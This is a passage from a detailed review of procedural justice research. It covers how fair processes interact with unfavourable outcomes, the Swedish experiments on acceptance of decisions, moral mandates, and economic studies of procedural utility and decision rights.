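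However, if the properly paid students took almost no money, better treatment could not have reduced their theft much further. The experiment shows that treatment matters to underpaid people, but it is therefore weaker evidence that properly paid people don't mind bad treatment.

### Four explanations

Brockner and Wiesenfeld discuss four explanations, which differ in what the homeowner is trying to learn or protect. For each explanation, the last column of the table gives a condition that should weaken the interaction if that explanation is right.

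| Explanation | Why the process matters more after a refusal | When it should matter less |
|---|---|---|
| Referent cognitions | She resents the refusal if she can picture a better result and the board has given her no good reason to accept this one | She cannot easily picture a better result |
| Attribution | She looks for the cause of the refusal, and an unfair procedure is an obvious candidate | The unfair treatment could not have affected the decision |
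| Self-interest | A fair procedure promises better results in future, so one loss matters less | She will never deal with the board again |
| Group value | Fair treatment assures her of her standing in the town, so she depends less on the permit | She doesn't care about belonging to the town |

Folger, Rosenfield and Robinson tested the first explanation in 1983 with 60 students, all of whom did badly after a change of rules. Some believed they would have done better under the old rules, and others believed they would have done just as badly. The researchers gave only some of them a good explanation for the change. A poor explanation affected anger and resentment more among students who believed they would have done better under the old rules. Since all the students had done badly, their reactions depended on the result they imagined as well as the one they got.

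A 1985 mock trial by Lind and Robin Lissak fits the attribution account. Winning raised defendants' satisfaction with the procedure more when the judge was a friend of the opposing lawyer. Losers could blame the friendship, and winners may have been especially pleased with the procedure because they had won despite the friendship.

To support the self-interest explanation, Brockner and Wiesenfeld cite a study of a year-long pay freeze at a manufacturing plant. Half of the employees in the study attended workshops where they learned that managers had considered their concerns and applied the freeze impartially. Employees who suffered more financial hardship had less trust in management and less commitment to the company, but only if they had not attended the workshops. The workshops may have made people expect better pay later, but they could also have made them feel respected, as the group-value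 account predicts.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by having a fair or unfair board grant or refuse permits, and varying the conditions in the last column of the table. One experiment might compare a board that used inaccurate plans with one that was rude only after it had voted. Finding the interaction only with the inaccurate plans would favor attribution. Another experiment might tell half the applicants that they were about to move away permanently, which should weaken the interaction if self-interest explains it. Varying all four conditions at once would require 64 groups, so a series of smaller experiments would be more practical.

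Existing results suggest that no single explanation is enough. The tactlessness of Greenberg's experimenter could not have caused the low pay, which is a problem for the attribution explanation. Many of the laboratory experiments were single encounters with no future rewards at stake, which is a problem for the self-interest explanation. Referent cognition theory is mainly about anger at whoever made the decision, but the interaction also appears in people's satisfaction with the outcome.

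Brockner and Wiesenfeld suggest that each explanation applies under different conditions. That may well be true, but researchers would have to specify those conditions in advance. Otherwise they could account for any failed prediction by saying that a different explanation applied.

### Blaming the authority

Brockner, Fishman and colleagues (2007), in *Procedural fairness, outcome favorability, and judgments of an authority's responsibility*, tested the attribution account more directly. In the first of three studies, 74 students imagined getting a poor, middling or excellent pay raise after a fair or unfair review. They held the boss more responsible for a poor raise if the review had been unfair, and gave the boss more credit for an excellent raise if the review had been fair.

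The second study surveyed 121 employees of a financial company that a large bank had bought about eight months earlier. The first two figures in each row are regression slopes, which show how strongly perceived fairness predicted each attitude among employees one standard deviation below and above the average for current outcomes.

| Attitude predicted by fairness | Worse outcomes | Better outcomes |
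|---|---|---|
| Holding management responsible | −0.81 | 0.01 |
| Commitment to the company | 0.66 | 0.17 |

Among employees with poor outcomes, those who thought the process was fair blamed management less and were more committed to the company. Controlling for blame weakened the link between fairness and commitment, as the attribution theory predicts. But this analysis used only the quarter of employees with the worst outcomes, about 30 people. The measure of blame was how far employees thought key decision-makers had "favored (or disfavored)" them, which is close to a measure of perceived bias. Employees who thought the process was unfair would probably report being disfavored even if blame did not explain their lower commitment.

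In the third study, of 186 people who had lost their jobs, blame largely accounted for the link between unfair treatment and anger, but only partly for the link between unfair treatment and commitment to suing. The study had no comparison group with a good outcome, and all the answers came from a single survey. The three studies make blame a plausible part of the explanation, but they did not test it against self-interest or group value.

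In the bank survey, adding the interaction to the analysis raised the explained variation in commitment from 67.7 to 69.1 percent, a small increase like the one in the Dutch court survey. Surveys may understate the interaction, though, because few respondents report a fair process with a bad outcome or an unfair process with a good one, and researchers need those combinations for comparison.

### A fair process can hurt the loser's self-esteem

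The interaction often reverses when people evaluate themselves, as it did among Gilliland's job applicants. In an experiment by Holly Schroth and Pri Shah, students received good or bad results on a test of managerial potential. The result affected their self-esteem more when they believed the assessment was fair. Their ratings of how fair the procedure and the result were showed the usual interaction.

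Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2002), in *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, investigated this reversal in four studies. One asked 240 students to imagine applying for a job. Some learned that the interviewing methods had given an accurate or inaccurate impression of them, and others that the letter announcing the decision was respectful or disrespectful. These are their average self-esteem ratings on a five-point scale:

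| What the students learned | Hired | Rejected | Effect of being hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate interview | 4.38 | 3.28 | 1.10 |
| Inaccurate interview | 3.77 | 3.51 | 0.26 |
| Respectful letter | 4.28 | 3.40 | 0.88 |
| Disrespectful letter | 3.92 | 3.34 | 0.58 |

Being hired raised self-esteem much more after an accurate interview than after an inaccurate one. The wording of the letter made a smaller difference, which was not statistically significant. This makes sense if people treat the result as evidence about themselves, because a letter's wording cannot change who gets the job. But a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the difference between the interview and letter effects is not significant either, so the study supports this explanation only weakly.

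The other studies are less convincing on their own. In a survey of 276 police officers, good outcomes predicted higher self-esteem only when a colleague had treated the officers fairly, but the whole analysis explained 3 percent of the variation in self-esteem. In an experiment with 111 students, the researchers tried to make one assessment seem fairer than another, but the students rated the two almost equally fair. The researchers then based their analysis on the students' fairness ratings instead, and so lost the advantage of random assignment.

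A survey of 229 dental hygienists found both patterns. It measured outcomes by how fairly the hygienists felt rewarded. Where they thought the dentist made decisions fairly, rewards were less closely linked to commitment to the dental office but more closely linked to self-rated job performance. The product of rewards and procedural fairness had a coefficient of −.05 for commitment and +.06 for performance.

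The two measures came from the same people in the same workplaces, so differences between settings cannot explain the reversal. But performance was measured by a single self-rating, which averaged 6.23 out of 7 among the hygienists. The survey also cannot show that fair decisions caused either pattern.

A careful hearing may help the homeowner accept the board's refusal, but it may also make her doubt that her design was any good. A study that measured only her support for the board would show the benefit of the hearing but not this doubt.

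### When people already distrust the authority

Even on measures of support for an authority, the usual interaction does not always appear. *Trust in Decision-Making Authorities Dictates the Form of the Interactive Relationship* reports a vignette experiment and four workplace surveys (two American, one Dutch and one British). None of the five studies found the usual interaction across all participants, but it appeared when the researchers took trust into account.

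People who trusted the authority reacted especially badly when they got both a bad outcome and an unfair process (the *low-low* pattern). People who distrusted the authority reacted especially well when they got both a good outcome and a fair process (the *high-high* pattern). According to the researchers, this happens because people interpret events in line with what they already expect, so their reaction changes only when both the outcome and the process surprise them.

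In the experiment, 247 adults imagined applying for a job. They read that the hiring manager was either trustworthy or untrustworthy and had considered either all nine parts of their assessment or only one. They then rated how attractive the organization was on a seven-point scale.

| Manager and result | One part considered | All nine considered | Effect of a fair process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, rejected | 2.90 | 4.94 | 2.04 |
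| Trusted, hired | 5.25 | 6.00 | 0.75 |
| Distrusted, rejected | 2.97 | 3.15 | 0.18 |
| Distrusted, hired | 4.02 | 5.03 | 1.01 |

A fair process helped rejected applicants most when they trusted the manager and almost not at all when they did not. This resembles the Swedish finding that voice failed to reduce protest against a supervisor with a reputation for bias. The difference between the high-trust and low-trust patterns was in the predicted direction in all four surveys and significant when the researchers combined them, but it was significant in only one survey alone. The high-high pattern on its own was not significant.

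The researchers suggest that the usual interaction may have been common in earlier studies because people trusted authorities more then, but they had no comparable measure of trust from those studies to test this. Another possible explanation is that Brockner and Wiesenfeld's way of counting results made the interaction look more universal than it was.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld thought that fair procedures could be an inexpensive way to carry out unpopular decisions. They retell a story in which Winston Churchill, criticized at home for signing Britain's declaration of war on Japan "your obedient servant," replied that "when you have to kill a man, it costs nothing to be polite." But they also warned that fairness may do little to soften a very bad outcome, such as a layoff without severance pay. The trust experiment suggests that fairness may also do little to help an authority that people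 already distrust.

A distrusted authority may not be able to win trust through fair procedures alone. Participants who imagined applying for a job, and had read that the manager was untrustworthy, rated the manager's trustworthiness at 2.43 after an unfair rejection and 2.75 after a fair one. The rating reached 4.11 only when the manager used a fair process and hired them. A single imagined application cannot show whether a long record of fair rejections would change their minds.

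## How much acceptance a fair procedure wins for an unwelcome decision

Hearings and referendums cost money, so a government considering them would want to know how much they increase acceptance of its decisions. This cannot be determined from surveys linking fairness ratings to acceptance, so Esaiasson and colleagues measured the whole effect of the actual procedure on people's willingness to accept a decision. They concluded that democratic governments can do little to win acceptance of unpopular policies by improving how they decide.

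### Four causal paths

In their model, an authority's procedure and the outcome both influence acceptance, along four paths:

- A runs from the actual procedure to perceived fairness.
- B runs from perceived fairness to acceptance.
- C runs from outcome favorability to perceived fairness.
- D runs from outcome favorability directly to acceptance.

Suppose a town decides on a congestion charge, either by referendum or by council vote, and researchers score every variable from 0 to 1. A referendum raises perceived fairness by 0.2 (A). Someone who rates the fairness of the process at 1 scores 0.5 higher on acceptance than someone who rates it at 0 (B). The referendum therefore raises acceptance by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Getting the decision one wanted raises perceived fairness by 0.3 (C) and also raises acceptance directly by 0.3 (D), so its total effect on acceptance is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.45.

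A referendum moves fairness ratings only a fifth of the way along the scale, so the town can't get most of B by holding one. Some people also call the process fair simply because they won. Readers of a survey could easily miss both points and conclude that fairness matters more than the result, because B is the largest of the four numbers.

The multiplication works only if a procedure affects acceptance solely by seeming fair. It also requires B, which is hard to measure because researchers can't assign perceived fairness at random. People who have already accepted a decision may call the procedure fair for that reason, which would make B too large. Researchers can avoid both problems by measuring the procedure's total effect, since they can assign procedures at random and compare acceptance directly.

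### Twenty-seven experiments and a national sample

Fifteen of the 27 main experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or elected representatives. The other 12 varied how one of these procedures worked, for instance whether the ballot was secret or people could discuss the issue first. Eighteen of the 27 were vignettes, most of them about banning religious symbols in schools.

In the nine field experiments, the researchers gave high school classes an average of about $290 each. Each class had to either donate the money to Doctors Without Borders or keep it for a celebration. The researchers chose classes because the students had a shared past and would have to live with the decision together. Students usually discussed the choice for about 20 minutes and stated their preference, and then the class reached its decision by the procedure the researchers had assigned. Afterwards,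 students rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to "accept and comply with the decision".

A 28th experiment tested the result on 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited Swedish panel. They imagined that their municipality had decided, either by referendum or through the local council, whether to ban begging, a heated national issue at the time. The table gives the coefficients for this sample and for one of the 27 main experiments, along with the simple average across all 27. The totals include any direct effect of the procedure.

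| Effect, with all variables scored from 0 to 1 | Travelers at Gothenburg station | Average of 27 experiments | 1,001 Swedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure on perceived fairness (A) | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Perceived fairness on acceptance (B) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Outcome on perceived fairness (C) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Outcome directly on acceptance (D) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total effect of procedure on acceptance | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
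| Total effect of outcome on acceptance | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

On the original seven-point scale, the average effect was about a quarter of a point for the procedure and about two points for the outcome.

Esaiasson and colleagues report coefficients of 0.33 for the outcome's total effect and 0.04 for the procedure's, a ratio of roughly eight, although they describe the outcome's effect as "about twice as strong." The ratio was close to two in only a few experiments, where the procedure had some of its largest effects. The procedure's total effect was statistically significant in 7 of the 27 experiments, and the outcome's was significant in all of them.

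The 27 tests are not independent, because some people must have counted in both experiments with travelers. Those experiments included 312 and 299 people, but the researchers recruited only 451. This overlap makes the number of significant results less impressive than it looks, but it is no reason to think that the procedure mattered more than the figures suggest.

### How winning changes fairness ratings

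The outcome significantly affected perceived fairness in 25 of the 27 experiments. On average, getting the preferred decision raised fairness ratings about twice as much as getting the supposedly fairer procedure did (0.23 versus 0.12).

Esaiasson and colleagues relate this to motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion that suits them. Some of it could also be sensible inference. For example, a parent who is sure that banning religious symbols would harm children may reasonably doubt that the officials who imposed a ban looked carefully at the evidence.

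How much an unfavorable decision lowers people's fairness ratings seems to depend on the issue. In a Norwegian experiment reported in *S.I. 14 Outcome favorability effect across the three experiments*, losing lowered ratings by 0.45 when the decision was about road tolls for diesel cars and by 0.15 when it was about begging. Perhaps more people felt that the tolls would affect them personally.

### A fairer vote and no more acceptance

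One of the field studies shows how a procedure can seem much fairer without winning acceptance. Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam (2012), in *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs*, assigned 12 school classes with 215 students to four procedures for deciding about the money. Either the class voted or the teacher decided, with or without a discussion first. The students then rated the fairness of the process from 1 to 7:

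| Average fairness rating | Discussion first | No discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Class votes | 5.93 | 6.02 |
| Teacher decides | 4.80 | 3.64 |

Voting made a large difference. Discussion added nothing to a vote, but it helped when the teacher decided, even though the researchers had stressed that the teacher could ignore what the students said. Both voting and discussion seemed to work by making students feel they had influence, not by making the decision look better, which is what many theorists of deliberation would expect.

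Persson and colleagues report these ratings as perceived legitimacy, although the students were asked about fairness, and the article has no results for acceptance. The acceptance results appear to be reported with the 27 experiments, which include one with the same number of classes, the same task and the same group sizes. Voting raised perceived fairness by 0.27 on the 0-to-1 scale, but its total effect on acceptance was −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Letting students talk before the teacher decided raised perceived fairness by 0.17 and acceptance by 0.015.

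One explanation is that students expect to go along with whatever their class or teacher decides, which leaves little room for a better procedure to increase acceptance. Winning also had a smaller average effect on acceptance in the field experiments (0.21) than in the vignettes (0.39), which fits this explanation. But the researchers assigned only three classes to each of the four procedures, so a quarrel or an unpopular teacher in one class could have shifted the results.

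### Are the two effects comparable?

The comparison between procedure and outcome is somewhat uneven. Winning and losing are as far apart as the outcomes of a yes-or-no decision can be, while most of the procedures were respectable ways to decide something in a democracy. Comparing a referendum with a bribed council would probably have shown a larger effect of procedure.

An authority may have more to lose by cheating than it can gain by improving a process that people already find tolerable. In one classroom experiment, the researchers interfered with some classes after a vote and made them vote again, favoring the side that had just lost. Acceptance was 0.135 higher, or 0.8 points on the seven-point scale, in classes where the first vote stood. This was the largest total effect in any of the 12 experiments that compared versions of the same procedure, and about half the effect of the outcome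 in that experiment.

Esaiasson and colleagues limit their claim to tolerable processes, the kind available to a decent democratic government. A referendum is probably the most effective of these, but in most countries a government can rarely hold one. Whether experts or elected representatives made the decision hardly ever affected whether people accepted it. The researchers still think governments should follow agreed procedures, because these are a civilized way to settle disagreements even when the losers remain unhappy.

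A government most needs losers to accept its decisions, so the average effect of a fair procedure could be misleading if the effect is larger among losers than winners. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found this pattern in 45 samples, but Esaiasson and colleagues found no sign of it. Most of their experiments were too small to detect a modest difference between the two groups, since none of the main 27 had more than 312 participants. The national sample is more informative, but its total effect of procedure was so small (0.024) that even if procedure had no effect on winners, its effect on losers would probably have been modest.

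Arnesen reached a similar conclusion in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, which reports two survey experiments with the general population. He expected people to find a decision more legitimate when they had influenced it and when it went their way. Those who got the result they wanted found the decision much more acceptable, but having influence generally made no difference. Arnesen takes this to support the idea that citizens prefer a "stealth democracy" in which they're hardly involved. This interpretation goes further than his results, because people may want a say even if having one does not reconcile them to losing.

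### Concessions by losing politicians

Authorities might also try to change how fair a decision seems after they have made it. The three experiments in *How to be Gracious about Political Loss* (2022), with 4,700 Norwegians and Swedes in total, tested messages from politicians on the losing side. In one version, a party leader called the decision disappointing and wrong but said this was part of living in a democracy.

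The message doesn't change the procedure, so it offers a rough test of path B. If perceived fairness increases acceptance, a message that makes losers think the process was fairer should also make them more accepting. According to *S.I. 3 Effects on losers*, the message raised fairness ratings among the 481 losers in the Swedish experiment by 0.88, nearly as much as winning did. But it raised their willingness to accept the decision by only 0.13, with a margin of error of about half a point, and their intention to comply by 0.06.

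*Chapter 7 Main effects* reports a different result from the first Norwegian experiment, where the message raised fairness by 0.35 and acceptance by 0.29 among winners and losers combined. This is better evidence that B is real, although a loser may also accept a decision because her own party's leader has done so, whatever she thinks of the process. A leader who merely complained had no clear effect in either country.

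The message also seemed to work less well on people who cared more about the issue. Among Norwegians on the losing side, *S.I. 6 Effects on losers* gives an estimated 0.54 gain in perceived fairness for those who rated the issue's importance at 2 out of 5. For those who rated it at 5, the estimate was 0.20 and not statistically significant.

### Moral conviction about the outcome

The psychologist Linda Skitka has argued that process matters much less to people who think only one outcome is morally acceptable. She calls such a position a *moral mandate*. In her account, people defend their moral mandates to protect their sense of themselves as good. When a fair procedure produces an outcome that violates a mandate, its fairness does little to satisfy them, and they start looking for flaws in the procedure.

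Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, tested this with criminal trials. They first asked 61 students what makes a trial just. The students agreed strongly that the guilty must be convicted and the innocent acquitted, averaging above 7 on a nine-point scale. They were neutral, averaging 5.08, about accepting that some guilty people go free because nobody can prove their guilt beyond doubt.

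Another 136 students read one of 12 versions of a newspaper account of a murder trial. The versions varied in whether the defendant was clearly guilty, clearly innocent or possibly either, whether the police and the court behaved properly, and whether the jury convicted. Students who knew whether the defendant was guilty judged fairness by whether the verdict was right. Proper procedure mattered only to those who could not tell. In a second study, people thought a guilty man's death equally fair whether a court had sentenced him or a vigilante had killed him.

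Only about 11 people read each of the 12 versions in the first experiment, so it could have missed a moderate effect of procedure. The vigilante study is harder to dismiss because the violation was so extreme.

But moral conviction may not explain either result. Readers who knew the defendant was guilty also knew which verdict was correct. Fairness heuristic theory predicts that people rely less on the process when they can judge the outcome directly, whether or not they feel strongly about it. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling all participants the correct answer to a morally trivial dispute, such as who owns a lost umbrella. If procedure stopped mattering there too, knowing the correct answer would be enough to explain the effect.

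Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen studied conviction in a real dispute, the custody fight over five-year-old Elián González. His mother had drowned bringing him from Cuba to Florida, and his relatives in Miami wanted to keep him from being returned to his Cuban father. Weeks before federal agents seized the boy in a raid, the researchers asked a national random sample of Americans how fairly the government was handling the case and how strongly they felt about the right result. Skitka and Houston report that the strength of people's moral mandates best predicted whether they later accepted the decision and thought the outcome and procedure fair. Adding their earlier fairness ratings did not significantly improve the prediction.

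Skitka (2002) developed the idea into her value protection model in *Do the Means Always Justify the Ends*. Napier and Tyler (2008) re-examined the model in *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice*, citing the large literature in which just procedures make people more accepting of decisions they dislike or think unfair. Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended their analysis in a reply, *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns*. They maintained that fairness ratings from before a decision have little or no effect on how people judge it, although these ratings sometimes predict how fair people later think the procedure was.

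Using the earlier fairness ratings is a good way to keep the outcome from influencing them. In the González case, though, people gave those ratings before they had seen armed agents take the child, so the ratings leave out the most memorable part of the procedure. The study therefore shows that early impressions of fairness did not determine whether people with strong convictions accepted the decision, but it provides less evidence about how much acceptance the government lost because of the raid.

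### Decisions about one person

Policies affect many people at once, whereas most research on procedural justice concerns decisions about an individual. Esaiasson and colleagues note this limit, giving a refused building permit as an example of an individual decision. They cite a suggestion by Kwok Leung, Kwok-Kit Tong and Allan Lind that procedures matter less when people react to a decision collectively. This is plausible, since a planning board that listens to a homeowner pays attention to her in particular, while in a referendum she is one of thousands of voters.

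Experiments on individual decisions have found larger total effects on acceptance or on the intention to protest. Examples are the 1990 experiment on work goals, the Swedish bonus experiment (when the supervisor had a reputation for being unbiased) and the Dutch vignette about a fine.

However, those experiments also compared more extreme procedures. Their authorities refused to listen or interrupted, while the Swedish policy experiments mostly compared acceptable ways to decide. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference is due to the type of decision. Researchers could find out by using the same contrast for both types, such as comparing a board that hears objections with one that refuses to, first for a single permit and then for a plan for the whole town.

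*Will citizens take no for an answer?* (Esaiasson, 2010) examines decisions about individuals. In two scenario experiments, officials delivered the same unfavorable decision but behaved better or worse while doing so. Their conduct affected acceptance, but much less than perceived fairness of treatment did, as one would expect if conduct affects acceptance mainly by changing those perceptions.

He also found that people who believed they had a moral right to a favorable decision were less likely to accept a refusal, regardless of how officials treated them. If the homeowner thinks the board has denied her something she is entitled to, a courteous hearing may do little to make her accept the decision, even though it is about her alone.

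### Acceptance now and legitimacy later

A government may also care more about keeping people's trust over many decisions than about winning acceptance of one. Esaiasson and colleagues think fair procedures could help keep that trust even where they do not reconcile anyone to a particular policy. Procedures affected perceived fairness in most of their experiments, and many researchers believe that perceived fairness builds legitimacy over time. Tyler's traffic court study in Evanston fits this idea.

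But the effects of outcomes can also accumulate. Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2008), in *Morality and justice*, conclude from their review that when people have strong moral convictions, their later view of an authority's legitimacy depends partly on whether it reached the result they consider right. Someone who keeps losing on issues that matter to her may come to doubt the procedure, as path C would predict, and then trust the government less despite its hearings.

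The Swedish experiments cannot settle this because they measured acceptance only once, right after each decision. Researchers could test it better by assigning procedures to school classes or clubs for a year, letting them make a series of real decisions, and then measuring how members respond to one that most of them oppose. There appears to be no experiment of this kind, and no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the test of all four paths.

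## What people give up to have a decision made fairly

A homeowner who takes a refusal better after a hearing hasn't given up anything to get the hearing. Only the trade-off test can show what she would give up for one. Economists have done most of the research using this test, and they call what people gain from the process *procedural utility*.

*Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) defines procedural utility as the well-being people get from living and acting under institutionalized processes, whatever those processes deliver. It traces this well-being to three needs that many psychologists consider innate: to direct one's own actions, to belong and be respected, and to feel competent. Most economists infer what people value only from their choices, but Frey and colleagues also use satisfaction surveys as evidence.

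### A price for a hearing

In most economic models, a person's utility depends only on the outcome *x*, so economists write it as *U*(*x*). Adding the procedure *p* gives *U*(*x*, *p*), which lets the same permit be worth more or less depending on how the town decided. (Designers of an AI system face a similar choice when they write its reward function, the score that training pushes the system to increase.) Here are some invented values for the homeowner:

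| Worth to her | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Permit granted | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| Permit refused | $0 | $3,000 |

A researcher first offers her a 60 percent chance of a permit without a hearing, which is worth 0.6 × $20,000 = $12,000 on average. He then offers a hearing with a lower and lower chance of a permit, until she values the two offers equally. This happens at 50 percent, because a permit after a hearing is worth $21,000 to her and a denial after a hearing is worth $3,000, and 0.5 × $21,000 + 0.5 × $3,000 is also $12,000. She is willing to give up ten percentage points, or $2,000, for the hearing.

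The $2,000 is an average of what the hearing is worth to her if she wins ($1,000) and if she loses ($3,000), so a town couldn't learn from this price alone what a hearing does for the people it refuses. The calculation also assumes she doesn't mind risk. And if she suspects that speaking to the board will help her, whatever the researcher says, some of the $2,000 is for a better chance of winning.

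Frey and colleagues point out that workers who value how a company makes decisions should be willing to work there for lower pay. They add that there is no simple exchange rate between process and outcome, because the two interact.

Sometimes the offer of money is part of the procedure. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found that support for an unwanted public facility fell when villagers were offered money to accept it. Frey and colleagues think that the villagers saw the offer as a bribe, and that people prefer compensation that addresses their particular worry, such as soundproofing for homes near an airport. Another possibility is that a large payment made the facility look more dangerous. Either way, asking the villagers how much money they wanted would have changed what the researcher was trying to measure.

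### Is a fair process just another outcome?

If the homeowner values a hearing, the hearing is arguably one of the outcomes she wants. Frey and colleagues accept that anyone may use "outcome" this way, but note that economists in practice use it to mean things like income. They compare procedural utility to transaction costs, which were always costs but became easier to study once they had a name. These are good reasons to have a separate term, though they don't show that process and outcome are different kinds of thing.

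The economist Amartya Sen made the distinction more precise by separating the *culmination outcome*, which is the bare result, from the *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes how the result came about. In his example, a guest at a garden party hopes to get the most comfortable chair but won't rush to take it. She is delighted if the host leads her to it. Rushing to the chair and being led to it have the same culmination outcome, but she wants only the comprehensive outcome in which the host leads her there.

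Sen applied the idea to whole societies. He doubted that anyone could judge how well off people are while "ignoring altogether the process that led to that distribution", which might have been charity, taxation or torture. He was equally critical of the philosopher Robert Nozick, who went to the opposite extreme by giving rights of liberty and property great weight almost regardless of their results. Sen replied that a society could respect all of those rights and still suffer a gigantic famine. In terms of *U*(*x*, *p*), someone who would accept any famine to preserve the right procedure *p* would accept any outcome *x*, however bad, to keep it.

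### One permit and two claimants

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave an example of a preference that conflicts with *expected utility theory*, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The conflict arises if outcomes are described without the procedure that produced them. Suppose a town can issue only one more permit, and Ana and Ben have equally good claims to it. The town is indifferent between giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben, but would rather toss a coin than pick one of them.

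In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If the results are just "Ana gets it" and "Ben gets it", then

*U*(coin) = ½*U*(Ana) + ½*U*(Ben) = *U*(Ana),

because the town values the two results equally. The coin toss can't be better than giving the permit to Ana, yet the town thinks it is.

The contradiction disappears if each result includes the procedure that produced it. Suppose an award is worth 12 after a fair coin toss, whoever wins, and 10 if the town simply chooses the winner. The toss is then worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 12 = 12, so the town can prefer it without violating the theory.

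Counting the procedure as part of the outcome also gives the town a reason to stop after one toss. Suppose the coin comes up for Ana. Her award is already the result of a fair toss, so another toss adds nothing. If the town looked only at who gets the permit, but still thought tossing better than choosing, it would have to toss again after every result and would never issue the permit.

However, this solution makes the theory very permissive. A town that prefers Ana on Tuesdays could claim to be just as rational by counting the day as part of the result. Researchers therefore need separate evidence about which features of a process people care about.

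Many people don't share Diamond's liking for lotteries. Frey and colleagues report a survey by Frey and Werner Pommerehne in which only 14 percent of respondents thought a random draw was a fair way to allocate scarce goods. Raising the price seemed unfair to 73 percent, and first come, first served seemed unfair to 24 percent. In a survey of 900 people about where to put a noxious facility, 32 percent found a lottery acceptable, compared with 39 percent for a referendum and 79 percent for negotiation. But respondents may have been thinking about the results, since these procedures would probably give the goods or the facility to different people.

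*Rituals of Reason* (2025) addresses this by keeping the odds equal. In two experiments, participants chose between an open lottery and an equally unpredictable procedure with the same success rate to decide which half of them would get a reward. They tended to avoid the lottery, especially when the alternative resembled a contest of merit. Expected gains cannot explain this if participants believed the odds were equal. Some may not have, since people often overrate their chances in a contest that seems to suit them. But the experiments suggest that Ana and Ben might want the town to give a reason, even a poor one, instead of tossing a coin.

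### Fair draws and loaded ones

In experiments where people can turn down money, researchers can observe how much people will give up over an unfair process instead of asking them. Suppose a random draw gives a participant $2 and her partner $8, and neither gets anything if she rejects the split. If she would accept it after a fair draw but rejects it after a biased one, she has given up $2 because the draw was biased.

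In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) used two games. In the first, one player made a proposal and the other accepted or rejected it. The available proposals sometimes included an equal division and sometimes an unbiased lottery over unequal divisions. The pattern of acceptances and rejections was similar in both cases, so participants treated the unbiased lottery as an acceptable substitute for an equal division. In the second game, a random draw chose the offer, and participants accepted a lopsided offer more readily when the draw was unbiased than when it was biased.

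Expected gains don't explain the second result, because participants responded after the draw, when the offer was worth the same whichever draw had produced it. Anger at a greedy partner doesn't explain it either, since nobody had chosen the offer. Bolton and colleagues found that no existing model of fairness could account for both games. They extended one of their own models, in which people care about their share relative to others', to cover procedures too. But they did this after seeing the data, so the extended model's fit to those data isn't a test of it.

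They also found that fair procedures and fair allocations are linked. This makes sense for lotteries, where a loaded draw is unfair because it gives one person a smaller share on average. People may be judging chances by the same standard of equality as amounts, so someone who gives up $2 to avoid a loaded draw might give up nothing for a more courteous official.

In 2020, Sugden and Wang tried to study unequal rules that made almost no difference to anyone's prospects. Two people played a card game in which the highest card won, and under the unfair rules one of them could replace her card more often than the other. The winner got nine lottery tickets and the loser three. The players then took turns deciding whether to take three of each other's tickets, two of which would be destroyed. Players took more tickets after playing under unfair rules than under fair ones, including players whom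 the unfair rules had favored.

Chlaß (2026), in *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions*, argues that these results can't be interpreted. If the extra replacement cards improved a player's chance of winning, the loser may have been angry about the money. If they didn't, the rules had not really given the players unequal opportunities. The second stage, which was used to measure reactions to unequal opportunity, was itself unequal. By her count, the loser of the card game, who moved first, nearly always had more choices.

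The first objection seems too strict, because someone can reasonably resent rules that favor her opponent even if they barely change the odds. But players may have thought the extra cards mattered more than they did, and the experiment cannot rule this out. The destruction of tickets is also a poor measure of what players would give up for a fair process, because a player who takes three tickets still gains one after two are destroyed, at least until the other player retaliates.

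### The premium on keeping control

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured what people will pay to make a decision themselves. A person may keep control simply because they expect to decide better than someone else would, so the researchers had each participant value the same prospects twice, once with the decision right and once without it.

A participant in the role of principal could keep the right to run a project or hand it to an agent. Whoever ran it chose how much effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand the project over. At that level she should have been indifferent between keeping control and delegating, and each option gave her a known set of chances and payoffs. The researchers later showed her the two sets as ordinary lotteries, with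 nobody in charge, and measured how much she valued each.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a participant values a lottery with the same payoffs as delegating at $14 and one with the same payoffs as keeping control at $12. If she considered delegating and keeping control equally good, control itself must have been worth about $2 to her. The large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond their material benefit.

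This method accounts well for expected gains and beliefs about the agent, because the principal's own answer includes the agent's minimum effort. However, participants may not all have understood the minimum. Someone who treated it as an opening demand in a negotiation would set it too high, which would look like a preference for control.

Even if the premium is real, the principal pays it to keep the decision for herself, not to make the process fair, and the agent gets less say as a result. In Thibaut and Walker's terms she is paying for decision control, whereas most research on procedural justice is about people who have no decision control and want a hearing. An official who loves being in charge could even be less willing to give other people a fair process.

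The same problem affects some of the evidence Frey and colleagues cite. In British, German and Swiss surveys, self-employed people were more satisfied with their work than employees with similar pay and hours. Frey and Matthias Benz attribute the difference to procedure, because the self-employed do not have to obey a boss. They concede that being one's own boss could also count as an outcome, and that surveys cannot hold every feature of a job constant. People may also like their independence without thinking their old boss's decisions were unfair.

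### A fine imposed or voted in

Voting gives people a share in the decision without putting any one of them in charge. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) tested whether people respond differently to the same rule if they voted for it. Earlier studies had found that farmers, workers and taxpayers cooperate more with rules they helped make, but groups that adopt a rule may have been more cooperative to begin with.

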